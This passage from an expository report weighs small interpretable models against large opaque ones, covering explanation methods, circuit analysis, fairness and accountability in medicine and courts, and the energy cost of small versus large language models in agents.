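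- *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) used decision trees and logistic regression, so that nobody could blame a misunderstanding on an inaccurate explanation. People still read things into the explanations that these had left unspecified.
- In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicting demand for bikes had an average error of 108.75 with a visible model and 115.90 with a hidden one, which was not a significant difference. Letting people adjust the model's predictions had a clearer effect. The average error was 128.3 for people who could not change them and 100.0 for people who could change them freely.

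The broadest evidence is Sargent and colleagues' meta-analysis of 89 experiments. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* reports that the meta-analysis found transparency reduced errors, sped up work and made people more aware of the situation, but may have made them rely too much on the system when it was wrong. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes the gain in accuracy as large. So the accuracy results of the apartment experiments may be unusually discouraging, while their result on overlooked mistakes fits the wider pattern.

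However, "transparency" in these experiments could mean showing users the raw data or the system's confidence in its answer, which a large model can also provide. In Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, it meant telling people how accurate a cancer-detection system was. This information made their decisions worse in simulated mammography, but the study did not test the value of seeing a model's workings.

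### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

If an after-the-fact explanation could make a large model understandable, the small model would lose much of its advantage. Rudin argues that no such explanation can be fully faithful:

1. An explanation that was completely faithful to a model would compute exactly what the model computes.
2. People could then use the explanation in place of the model, which would mean that the model had been understandable all along.
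3. So any explanation of a truly opaque model must be wrong somewhere.

An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. Rudin thinks that someone who cannot tell whether an explanation is correct has no reason to trust the explanation or the model.

She adds that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still describe a different calculation. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin says COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Since race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only the other two. She would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

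Crook and colleagues answer that an explanation can be faithful without being complete. Rudin's argument rules out explanations that are both. A partial explanation could never replace the model, but it may still be true, and it may be all that someone needs. Grote describes neural networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays by relying on things like text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output, can expose a flaw like this. A hospital that learns its network relies on printed text instead of the lungs has enough reason to reject it, even without a complete explanation.

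The reply works better for finding a fault than for ruling one out. To show that a model is free of racial bias, someone would have to know that nothing else in it tracks race. Crook and colleagues accept that saliency maps show only the most important features and may miss a less important one that matters for bias.

Partial explanations can also be false, but researchers can test for this. Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps of a trained network with those of an untrained one with random parameters. If the two maps look alike, the map can't be showing what the network learned. Crook and colleagues report that some methods, including the popular Grad-CAM, passed this test, while guided backpropagation failed. They conclude that Rudin's objection is fair for methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, but too sweeping for methods that use its internal structure.

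Even a faithful saliency map may explain very little. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look almost identical. They show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes measuring what explanations lose by building new predictors from them and testing how well those predict. The opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an understandable model trained directly on the data. The predictors built from explanations lost little of the opaque model's accuracy. The paper concludes that this evidence leans against Rudin but does not settle the matter. Her point about COMPAS still applies, because similar predictions do not prove similar calculations.

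The same study illustrates another of Rudin's worries, that people who explain an opaque model have two models to check instead of one. LIME, a widely used tool, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the cases around it. During development, the researchers found that reading the most obvious entry in LIME's output reversed every explanation, so a factor that raised the prediction appeared to lower it. They added an automatic test to catch the error, which a hospital using the tool might never have noticed.

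Explanations can nevertheless help people do a job. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports preregistered experiments on factory inspection at Siemens, on a medical task, and with non-experts online. On most measures, people who received explanations outperformed people who used the same kind of AI without them. One exception was the share of diseases detected in the medical experiment, for which the researchers could not confirm an improvement. These results support Crook and colleagues' claim that a partial explanation can be enough for a particular purpose. They do not show whether a simple model would have helped more, because nobody in the comparison used one.

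A general language model can also explain itself in words when asked. Lipton warned about a similar earlier approach, in which one model chose actions in a game and a second model, trained on human players' comments, gave reasons for them. Those reasons could sound plausible without describing how the first model chose. He added that people do this too, as when "leadership" in college admissions disguises racial or gender discrimination.

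The line between explaining a model and building an understandable one is less clear than Rudin's argument suggests. Grote discusses a neural network for mammograms that works like the one Rudin's colleagues built for birds, comparing each suspicious area with examples that radiologists marked. He calls this moderate interpretability, as opposed to the strong interpretability of a short decision tree, and wonders whether it matters that the comparison is built into the network's last layers instead of added on top. In the mammogram study, the radiologists had an AUC of 0.91 and the network's was about 0.07 lower. Grote still prefers this approach for medicine because he doubts that short trees can match neural networks on medical images.

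### Looking inside neural networks

Crook and colleagues describe two methods for investigating what the parts of a network trained on images do. One generates pictures that activate a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible, to show what that part responds to. The other measures how much a concept chosen by a person, such as "striped" or "female", affects the classification.

In language models, researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of connections that carries out one task. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested how much the circuit they find depends on their choices. It used GPT-2 small, an early language model that is tiny by today's standards, and a task in which the model must identify who receives something. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

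Someone looking for the circuit has to choose, among other things, a search method, a way of switching off the other connections, a measure of success and a threshold. The study's plan covered 18,480 combinations of defensible choices. The resulting claims about the circuit had a flip rate of 0.73, where 0 would mean they never changed. The rate was still 0.57 when the circuit's size was ignored. Two careful teams could therefore study the same small model and reach different conclusions about how it works.

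The model's small size made the test more informative, because the researchers could meaningfully compare a circuit with random sets of connections of the same size, but the explanations were still unstable. Anyone studying a larger model faces the same choices, so the instability is a problem for hopes of understanding large models too. However, a result for one old model and one task cannot show how newer methods perform on current models.

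Another approach is to train transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with most of their connections set to zero, so each part interacts with few others. If this worked at scale, people could understand parts of a general model without making it small.

### A small model of moral judgements

Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, built a small transformer so that they could study it. It has two layers and 104,000 parameters, and it predicts answers from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash that will kill somebody. They trained it on more than three million answers, and it correctly predicted 77% of the answers to dilemmas it had not seen.

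The model receives each dilemma as counts of 23 types of character on each side, such as doctors, criminals or cats, rather than as text, so every input has a plain meaning. The researchers chose a version that scored 77.1% over a larger one that scored 77.5%, because they thought a model that was easier to analyse was worth the loss of 0.4 percentage points.

They first gave the model 20,000 invented dilemmas and measured how each character changed its preference, allowing for the size of the groups. A pregnant woman on one side raised the probability of saving that side by 12 percentage points, and a girl raised it by 9. A criminal lowered it by 10, an old woman by 6 and a homeless person by 4. This is the study's most readable result, but anyone could run the same experiment on a large opaque model, because it requires only the model's answers and no access to its workings.

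Goel and colleagues then measured how closely the model's attention, which controls how it combines its inputs, correlated with five biases. The bias against criminals appeared almost entirely in the first layer, and the preference for humans over animals mostly in the second. They suggest that engineers could use this to correct a bias where it arises, but they did not try it. A correlation with attention also does not prove that a layer causes the bias.

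Finally, they searched for the neurons that weigh the two sides against each other. They worked out a moral weight for each character from the model's own choices, and used these weights to calculate which side should win each dilemma. The model agreed with this calculation in 92.1% of cases. Always giving the more common answer would have agreed in 77.7%, so the model's margin over that simple strategy was 14.4 percentage points. The search picked out 45 of the 256 neurons in one part of the second layer. Switching them off reduced the agreement by 1.2 points, so they accounted for

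1.2 / 14.4 ≈ 8.3%

of the margin. Switching off random groups of the same size made almost no difference, which suggests that the 45 neurons do contribute. But more than nine-tenths of the margin survived without them, either because other parts of the network do most of the work or because they can take over.

Reading all of this model's parameters at one per second would take 29 hours, and its designers chose its inputs and structure to make it easy to analyse. They still located only a small part of the calculation, so they understand the model far less fully than a nurse understands CURB-65.

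Goel and colleagues leave larger language models to future work. The experiment with invented dilemmas should transfer easily, since it needs only a model's answers. The internal analysis may not transfer as easily, because a language model has no separate input for each character. It must infer from the text who is in danger, which may spread a bias across many more layers and neurons. Even if the bias against criminals were in one layer of such a model, knowing its position in the small model would be little help in finding it.

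## What is understanding a model worth, and can it outweigh better results?

Understanding a model can be worth some loss of accuracy, but usually only because it leads people to better decisions. The main exception is fairness to the people a decision affects, which can matter even when the decisions are no better. Fairness counts for more when a hospital decides who gets the last bed than when it makes a diagnosis.

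### Reasons to want understanding

The standard example of catching an error is the pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who described the case in 2015, found that a neural network predicted deaths most accurately, but they preferred a less accurate model with visible weights because they could change the weight for asthma to fit what doctors knew.

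This reason is instrumental, since it makes understanding valuable only as a means to fewer mistakes, and people can catch some mistakes without understanding the model. *Disciplining deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) discusses a case in which developers used spending on patients' care as a stand-in for how much care the patients needed. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients, so the system harmed them in particular. Anyone who knew that the model predicted spending could have suspected this problem without following any of its calculations.

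Scientists want to understand their models partly so that they can repair them. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes a case where researchers don't understand their simulations well enough to do that. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, has imaged the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. To work out the black hole's physical properties, researchers compare their observations with simulations of hot plasma in strong gravity. They checked the simulations against 11 observed facts, and none of the standard ones matched all 11. Six less conventional simulations did at first, but each failed at least one check when the researchers ran it for longer. The simulated physics may be incomplete, an observation may be wrong, or the numerical methods may be at fault. The researchers can't tell which, because they can't trace how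 each assumption affects the result.

Those simulations contain no machine learning. Doboszewski and Elder are more relaxed about opacity in some uses of machine learning, such as the search for asteroids in images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, and researchers used these to train a neural network that searched the whole archive. It found 2,487 possible new trails, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. Nobody needed to know how the network recognised a trail, because people could check the images themselves.

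Doboszewski and Elder would trust an opaque method if its training data cover a wide range of realistic possibilities, if researchers keep track of its biases, and if it has done well on problems that other methods have already solved. On new problems, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

A method can work well in one setting and leave scientists without an explanation when it fails in another. In cosmology, researchers trained a model to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10%. It worked on galaxies from the simulation it was trained on but not on those from a different simulation, and because the model was opaque, it was hard to find out why. Physicists often want to know why for its own sake, so insight is valuable to them even if it doesn't improve predictions, whereas a hospital deciding whether to send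 a patient home mainly needs an accurate prediction.

### Holding the owner to account

Accountability concerns the organisation that uses a model more than the model itself. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) compare such an organisation to an agent whose principal, the person the agent acts for, cannot easily see how well the agent is doing the job. They treat public agencies and private employers, landlords and lenders as agents of the public when these organisations make decisions that affect people's rights.

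Such an agent may spend too little on good decisions if outsiders cannot tell how much better it could do. It may also concentrate on the errors that bring blame. If a defendant reoffends after release, everyone can see the mistake, but few people notice when a court detains someone needlessly. Automation moves the discretion to whoever designs or buys the system, but it doesn't remove these incentives. Amazon, for example, used its past hiring decisions, which had favoured men, to train a program to screen job applicants, and the program put women at a disadvantage.

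Opacity makes these failings easier to hide. Cofone and Strandburg warn that designers may choose an opaque system for strategic reasons when a transparent one would do nearly as well. A hospital should therefore be wary when only the company selling an opaque model claims that nothing simpler would work.

Their remedy, however, is disclosure, and the owner of a large model can publish what it is meant to predict, what data went into it and how often it errs for each group of people, even if nobody can follow its calculations. Cofone and Strandburg propose that large differences in error between groups should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation could try to rebut. They think people exaggerate how far technical opacity prevents useful disclosure. If they are right, accountability gives a hospital a strong reason to reject a model whose details are kept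 secret, but a weaker reason to reject one because it is large.

Organisations often reply that people would exploit what they learned. Cofone and Strandburg answer that this is a serious risk only when the system relies on imperfect stand-ins for what it is meant to measure, people can change those stand-ins, the change is worth making, and it improves their score without making them more deserving. A loan applicant who learns that late payments count against them and starts paying on time isn't cheating, because they have become more deserving of the loan.

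Accountability in this sense is also a means to an end, because the public wants to see how an organisation makes decisions so that the organisation will make better ones.

### Fair procedure

New York City assigns pupils to schools using priority rules and random numbers and, according to Cofone and Strandburg, does not disclose the process to parents. A random number predicts nothing, so nobody can object that it is inaccurate. Parents can still object that they have no way to check whether the city applied its own rules to their child. That objection would be reasonable even if the city had made no mistakes, so it does not depend on results.

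The same complaint is more serious in a criminal court. A defendant who knows which facts went into a COMPAS score, and how they count, can look for the kind of typing error that has sometimes determined who got bail. Doboszewski and Elder accept opaque models in astronomy but see good reasons to prefer understandable ones in court. They think a person may have a right to know the reasons for a court's treatment of them, and may deserve assurance that race was not one of them.

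But a model that people can read may still not give them the justification they are owed. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish an explanation, which describes how a system reached a judgement, from a justification, which gives reasons to think the judgement is a good one. The three-rule list that is about as accurate as COMPAS predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20. A man of 19 can see from the list exactly why it flagged him, but not why his age should count against him. Knowing the rule does let him challenge its use of his age in court.

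In medicine, the value of a fair procedure may depend on the kind of decision. In a 2021 article that Fazelpour quotes, Boris Babic and colleagues suggest that accuracy may come first in diagnosis, while transparency should come first when a hospital allocates scarce resources. They call the lost accuracy "the price we pay for procedural fairness". According to Grote, they also hold that an algorithm that decides who gets treated first can be fair only if it uses medically meaningful facts.

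The distinction makes sense because a patient who needs a diagnosis and the hospital both mainly want a correct one, whereas two patients who need the same intensive-care bed have conflicting interests. The patient who doesn't get the bed can reasonably ask for reasons that they could check and dispute, and a lower score from a model gives them very little to dispute.

Fairness can justify only so much harm, though. Suppose the understandable rule picks patients who benefit less from the bed, so that more people die over a year. Those people also had a claim on the hospital, and a rule that everyone could read would not make up for their deaths. Babic and colleagues speak of giving up "some accuracy", and anyone who applies their view has to decide how much.

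Fairness to patients also doesn't always require a model they can read. Grote doubts that explaining a model's output to patients is the best way to involve them in decisions about their care, because interpreting charts and statistics would burden them too much. He would prefer that they learn how the model works in general from a doctor or a consent form.

### A lethal prejudice?

The philosopher Alex John London set out the best-known case against favouring simple models in medicine in 2019. His argument can be put in five steps:

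1. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know the relevant causes almost completely. In such fields, a good explanation is good evidence that something will work.
2. Medicine is different. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its workings remain uncertain. Their judgements about individual patients often rest on associations that they could not spell out.
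3. Where people know little about causes, a plausible theory can mislead them. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because they thought this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In medicine, careful testing is therefore a better guide than explanation.
4. A less accurate model misses diseases and sends healthy people for unnecessary tests.
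5. So, unless there is concrete assurance that patients will benefit in other ways that make up for this, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice".

London's conclusion is narrower than the famous phrase suggests. He objects only to a *blanket* preference, and he makes an exception where other benefits to patients offset the risk. A hospital with good evidence of such benefits could choose the less accurate model without contradicting his argument. The argument also doesn't apply where the simple model is just as accurate, which is fairly common for tables of data and uncommon for images, as discussed in earlier sections.

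London does not dismiss accountability or people's freedom from arbitrary power. He thinks regulators can protect both by approving a model only for tasks on which it has proved accurate, as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. Before doctors use the model, researchers should compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about. The hospital should keep checking it once it is in use.

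He also reads the asthma case differently. The network correctly predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die *given the care they usually received*. A hospital could use that prediction to find patients who need more than the usual care. Deciding who can safely receive less care requires knowing the effects of that care, which nobody should have expected to learn from these data. If the data had recorded each patient's treatment in more detail, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

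Asthma is unlikely to be the only such problem, because everyone's chance of survival in the data depends partly on how doctors treated them. Correcting the one weight that looks strange may leave others that look normal but are just as misleading. London adds that a readable model can tempt people to treat its associations as causes. One model linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance that a patient would return to hospital, but a doctor can't work out from that link what to do about it.

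London is right that reading the weights was not the only way to avoid the asthma error. But testing the model on patients it had not seen, the usual check, would have missed it. Those patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care, so the lower risk for asthma would have looked correct. A trial in which doctors acted on the predictions could have revealed the error, but perhaps only after patients with asthma had been harmed. Inspecting the weights before a trial takes little effort and might prevent that harm, which is a reason to do it whether or not the hospital eventually uses an understandable model.

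London wants hospitals to judge models by the same standards as drugs, but Grote points out that the results of drug trials usually carry over better from one place to another. A new camera, a different way of labelling records or a different mix of patients can make a model fail, even at another hospital in the same city. At a hospital in Thailand, a network for detecting diabetic eye disease could not grade many photographs because of poor lighting, although it had outperformed specialists during development. Every statistical model is vulnerable to changes like these, but Grote thinks networks with a huge number of inputs are especially so.

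So London's standard may require testing a model at each place that uses it, and testing it again as conditions change. A hospital that can't afford these tests may have to rely on its staff to notice when the model goes wrong, so it has more need to understand the model than a hospital that can.

### What clinicians do with the output

Hatherley and colleagues replied to London in 2022. They accept that opaque systems could do medicine a great deal of good and do not want to ban them, but they object that a model's accuracy is only one of the things that determine what happens to a patient. A clinician has to interpret the output, decide whether to believe it and choose a treatment, and each step can go wrong.

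The first of the two arguments they draw from this is about adoption. If clinicians dislike opaque models enough to ignore them, the extra accuracy helps nobody. Even if that dislike is mere prejudice, it gives developers a reason to build models that clinicians will use. This argument depends on attitudes that may change, and a hospital could respond by training its staff instead of changing its model.

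The second argument is that the preference may be justified. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is more common among experts in the field and when people find the program opaque. They also describe interviews in which some pathologists wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas for them to examine themselves. Pathologists who use it the second way may gain more from seeing why the system chose an area than from a slightly better choice of areas.

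Some invented figures show how a less accurate model could lead to better care. Suppose an opaque model is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, and clinicians always follow it. An understandable model is right for only 880, but clinicians can follow its reasoning and sometimes overrule it. They catch and correct 30% of its 120 errors, and wrongly overrule 1% of its correct outputs. The number of patients who get the right decision is then

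880 + 0.30 × 120 − 0.01 × 880 = 880 + 36 − 8.8 ≈ 907

This is seven more than with the opaque model. If the clinicians wrongly overrule 2% of the correct outputs instead, the number is

880 + 36 − 17.6 ≈ 898

and the opaque model is better by two. The ranking changes when clinicians wrongly overrule more than one correct output in 55. They do harm so easily because the model gives them 880 correct outputs to spoil and only 120 wrong ones to fix.

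The result also depends on how many errors they catch. If they wrongly overrule 1% of correct outputs, they must catch at least 24% of the errors for the understandable model to do better. A hospital cannot assume they will, since in the apartment experiments people who saw a simple model's weights were often worse at correcting its mistakes.

So far the comparison has favoured the understandable model by letting clinicians correct only that one. A doctor may also doubt an opaque model, for example because the patient looks much sicker than the output suggests. If clinicians caught 20% of the opaque model's 100 errors and wrongly overruled 1% of its 900 correct outputs, 900 + 20 − 9 = 911 patients would get the right decision, and the opaque model would again do better. The comparison therefore depends on how many more errors clinicians catch when they understand the model.

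In another respect, the example is too generous to the opaque model, since it assumes that clinicians always follow it. If they ignore it for one patient in ten, chosen more or less at random, and are right about 80% of those patients on their own, the total correct is 810 + 80 = 890, fewer than with the understandable model in either version of the example. Clinicians' willingness to use a model can therefore matter as much as their ability to catch its errors.

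Counting correct decisions is also a simplification, because some errors do more harm than others. Seven extra correct decisions would not be worth having if they spared seven people a night in hospital but one more person went home and died.

Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a preference for accurate opaque models may itself be a "lethal prejudice", a phrase London also uses. They are still fairly close to London on the main point, because both want trials that measure what happens to patients, and Grote credits London with this. If such a trial showed that patients did better with the less accurate model, London's own argument would favour that model. They disagree mainly about what to do before anyone has run the trial. London would put the burden of proof on those who want to give up accuracy, and Hatherley and colleagues don't think accuracy deserves that advantage.

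### Is it accuracy against understanding?

Restricting a model's form to make it interpretable sometimes lowers its measured accuracy. Fazelpour gives several reasons why the values behind accuracy and interpretability, such as good decisions and trust, may not conflict to the same extent, and thinks much of this debate starts from the mistaken assumption that they must.

A measurement may not capture what people care about. The system that predicted spending might have done so very accurately and still have misjudged who needed care. Similarly, an interpretable model can fail to gain the trust that its simplicity was supposed to bring. In one study that Fazelpour cites, people lost trust in predictions when they saw that these came from a simple decision tree.

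Another reason is that a model often works as part of a team. Fazelpour gives an example with two equally common types of patient. The figures measure error, so lower is better:

| Who decides | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Doctor | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Doctor with model 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| Doctor with model 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

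In the last two rows, either the doctor or the model decides about each type of patient, depending on which is better at that type. Model 1 is more accurate on its own, but pairing the doctor with model 2 gives better results because model 2 is good at the types of patient the doctor is bad at.

The example shows that the most accurate model need not produce the most accurate decisions. Model 2 could lead to better decisions even if it were completely opaque, as long as someone had found out from test results which patients it handles well. Understanding a model is useful here only if it helps divide the work between the model and the experts. Fazelpour thinks it sometimes does, because experts who have a better idea of how a model behaves can combine its output with their own knowledge.

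An update may raise a model's average accuracy while introducing errors in cases where doctors had learned to trust it. The doctors then rely on it where they shouldn't, and the doctors and model together may perform worse than before. A slightly less accurate update that stays reliable in those cases could be the better choice.

Fazelpour accepts London's view that accurate decisions can matter more than knowing why something works, but denies that this settles which model to choose, because people may make the most accurate decisions with a less accurate model that they understand.

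In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz ask when the choice requires a moral judgement at all. They call something a trade-off only if two aims cannot both be met and choosing between them is hard because each option is better in some relevant way. They argue that once people specify where and why they will use a model, they can sometimes settle the matter on grounds of knowledge alone. In the invented example, a hospital that wants as many correct diagnoses as possible and has found that the two systems score 907 and 900 faces no moral dilemma. But if the system with 907 made most of its errors on one ethnic group, or if the hospital were allocating beds, a better estimate of the totals would not settle the choice.

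Grote doubts that very simple models can match neural networks in medicine, but he suspects that some of the most impressive models have merely been fitted too closely to the tests researchers use to compare them. If an understandable model is less accurate, he sees a choice between technology that performs superbly under some conditions but can go badly wrong, and technology that people understand reasonably well and works consistently in different places. He prefers the second for medicine, and admits that this may be a value judgement.

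That preference assumes that understandable models are steadier. Grote gives reasons to expect this, such as that a model restricted to medically relevant features cannot rely on text printed on an X-ray, but he calls for more studies. If those studies found no difference in steadiness, much of his case for giving up accuracy would disappear.

### What the public prefers

Two citizens' juries, reported by S. N. van der Veer and colleagues in 2021, provide some evidence about whether ordinary people would choose understanding a model or getting better results. In a citizens' jury, a small group of people hear evidence on a question and discuss it before giving their view. According to Hatherley and colleagues, participants were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to support London's claim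 that patients care more about whether something works than about whether their doctor knows why.

The finding compares settings, so it does not show that nearly everyone would choose the more accurate medical model. Two juries are also a small sample of the public. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a job applicant or a defendant may have more reason than a patient to suspect that the organisation making the decision has different interests from theirs.

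Even a large and consistent majority would not settle the question. People who favour accuracy in medicine presumably do so because they want the best chance of getting well. In the first version of the invented example, the model with 88% accuracy gives them that chance, despite the other model's 90%. A person who chose the 90% model for its higher accuracy would be mistaken about how best to get well, and their wish to get well would be a reason to choose the 88% model.

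A majority also cannot give up a right that belongs to someone else. If a defendant is entitled to know why a judge refused bail, it makes no difference that most people, who do not expect to be in that position, would accept an opaque score in return for slightly less crime. But patients can make this choice about their own care. Someone who knowingly prefers the more accurate opaque system has a good claim to it, and so does someone who would rather have a doctor who can explain the result. This gives a hospital a reason to offer both systems where it can, which is possible for a diagnosis but not for deciding who gets a single bed.

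## Does the smaller model really use less energy and money?

For a single request, the smaller model usually uses less energy, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. The advantage shrinks as tasks get longer and can reverse, because a less reliable model wastes energy on attempts that fail. For one hospital, the electricity saved may be worth less than the time someone spends maintaining the model.

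### One request

*Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023) measured the electricity that 88 models used on ten tasks, such as classifying text, summarising it and generating images. A version of BERT trained to tell positive texts from negative ones caused emissions equivalent to 0.32 grams of carbon dioxide per thousand requests. BLOOMz-7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, caused 4.67 grams on the same kind of task, nearly 15 times as much.

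Size was only part of the reason. A classifier chooses between two labels, whereas a general model writes out "positive" or "negative" by choosing from its entire vocabulary. When finding the answer to a question in a given passage, even the smallest general models caused more than three times the emissions of a specialised BERT. The gap was narrower for summarising, where every model has to write text. Specialised models caused 4 to 10 grams of emissions per thousand summarising requests and general models 20 to 30, mostly because they were larger.

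These measurements are dated, since the largest general model had 11 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. The comparison also didn't hold accuracy equal, since the general models were on average better at classifying text. The amounts of electricity were also very small. Averaged over three tasks, a million requests to BLOOMz-7B used about 104 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $21 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

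Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 downloadable language models with 0.8 to 400 billion parameters on knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills. They measured the power that each model's graphics chips drew during the tests. The number of parameters a model used for each token predicted its energy use poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.28 to 0.52 (1 would mean identical rankings). The length of the model's output predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.70 to 0.79.

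Output length matters so much because many current models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Yang and Armour tested 44 models with and without this reasoning. Turning it on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and typically raised a model's average test score by 4.5 points, but 8 of the models did worse. In one comparison, Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning scored 77.6 and used about 27 times as much energy as Gemma-4-26B-A4B without it, which scored 79.5. Energy use also depends on the task. According to *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), a response that solves a problem takes on average 25 times as much energy as a response in a conversation.

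A model's size still affects its energy use when outputs are equally long. Gemma-3-12B used 23 times as much energy as the much smaller Gemma-4-E2B to write almost the same number of tokens, a far larger gap than their sizes would suggest. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates that energy per token rises in proportion to the number of parameters, but this follows from its assumption that the computation per token depends only on that number. A hospital comparing two language models would learn more by measuring the energy each uses on its own notes than by comparing their sizes.

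### Moving an agent's work to small models

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a job over many steps, using tools such as databases. Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that small language models should handle most of these steps, because most are narrow and repetitive. They call a model small if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

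Their central figure is that serving a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. They did not measure this themselves but cite a survey of small models and three web articles. The range is close to the ratio of the models' sizes (10 to 25), but Yang and Armour's results show how far energy use can differ from that ratio.

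Belcak and colleagues also estimate how many of an agent's calls to a large model could go to specialised small ones. They put the share at 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates other programs through their screens. They got these figures by listing what each agent uses its language model for and judging which uses a small model could handle. In MetaGPT, for example, they would give routine code to small models and leave system design and difficult debugging to a large one. They report no test of whether the agents still work with those calls replaced.

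Suppose the estimate for MetaGPT is right, all its calls cost the same, and a small model costs a tenth as much per call. The new cost, as a share of the old, is

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.46

so the company saves 54%. If the small model cost only a thirtieth as much, the saving would be 58%, hardly more, because the calls that stay with the large model now make up nearly the whole bill. Those calls include the planning and debugging, which probably produce the longest outputs, so the true saving may well be lower than either figure.

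### One finished task

The calculation so far assumes that the small model's work is as good as the large one's. An agent that gets one step wrong may have to start again, wasting the energy it has already used. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) therefore compares models by the energy they use per *completed* task.

They imagine a small model that gets each step right 95% of the time and a large one that gets it right 99% of the time. The small model uses a tenth of the energy per step. If a task has *n* steps and every one must succeed, the small model completes it with probability 0.95^*n* and the large one with probability 0.99^*n*. A model that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so

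energy per completed task = energy per step × *n* / *p*

Dividing the small model's figure by the large model's gives

0.1 × (0.99/0.95)^*n*

The small model uses less energy as long as this is below 1. Setting it equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives the crossover length, the number of steps beyond which the large model uses less:

*n* = ln 10 / ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 56

| Steps | Small model succeeds | Large model succeeds | Small model's energy as a share of the large model's |
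|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 10% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 23% |
| 56 | 6% | 57% | 101% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 618% |

The crossover depends much more on reliability than on energy per step. If the small model used a thirtieth of the energy instead of a tenth, the crossover would move from 56 steps to about 82. If its reliability rose from 95% to 98% instead, it would move to about 227. An engineer who wants to save energy with a small model should therefore reduce its error rate first.

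Most people would give up on the small model well before tasks reached the 56-step crossover, where it fails about 17 times for every success. Each failure also takes time, and Siraj and Barbati calculate a separate crossover for each resource. If the small model is only twice as fast per step, the large one finishes sooner on any task of more than 17 steps.

The derivation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, that one mistake ruins the whole attempt, and that the agent always runs to the end before anyone notices. It also assumes that detecting the failure costs nothing and that the agent tries again until it succeeds. Some of these assumptions put the small model at a disadvantage. If the agent stopped at its first mistake, the crossover in the example would be about 81 steps instead of 56. Real agents also sometimes correct their own errors. On the other hand, mistakes can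 make later mistakes more likely, and checking the result may take a person's time.

Some tasks, such as sending a payment, allow no second attempt. If the agent must have a 90% chance of succeeding the first time, the small model in the example can handle only 2 steps and the large one only 10. Siraj and Barbati suggest redesigning such tasks, for instance by having a person confirm each irreversible step.

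### Testing the crossover

Siraj and Barbati tested the formula by running 15 open models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on a single graphics card. In one synthetic task, the model had to keep a running total as a customer added and removed items. In the other, it had to change a customer's orders by calling the right tool with the right details, and many requests referred to earlier ones. Each model attempted 15 versions of each task, with up to 150 steps per version.

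On running totals of 20 steps, a model with 3 billion parameters used 0.39 kilojoules per completed task, while one with 27 billion used 4.2, nearly eleven times as much. At 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion parameters used 39 kilojoules, almost four times as much as one with 8 billion, though the model that used the least energy was still fairly small. Larger models start to save energy at shorter task lengths when the steps are harder. The 27-billion model was never the best choice for running totals, even at 150 steps, but for changing orders, where the steps are harder, it used the least energy from about 50 to 60 steps onwards.

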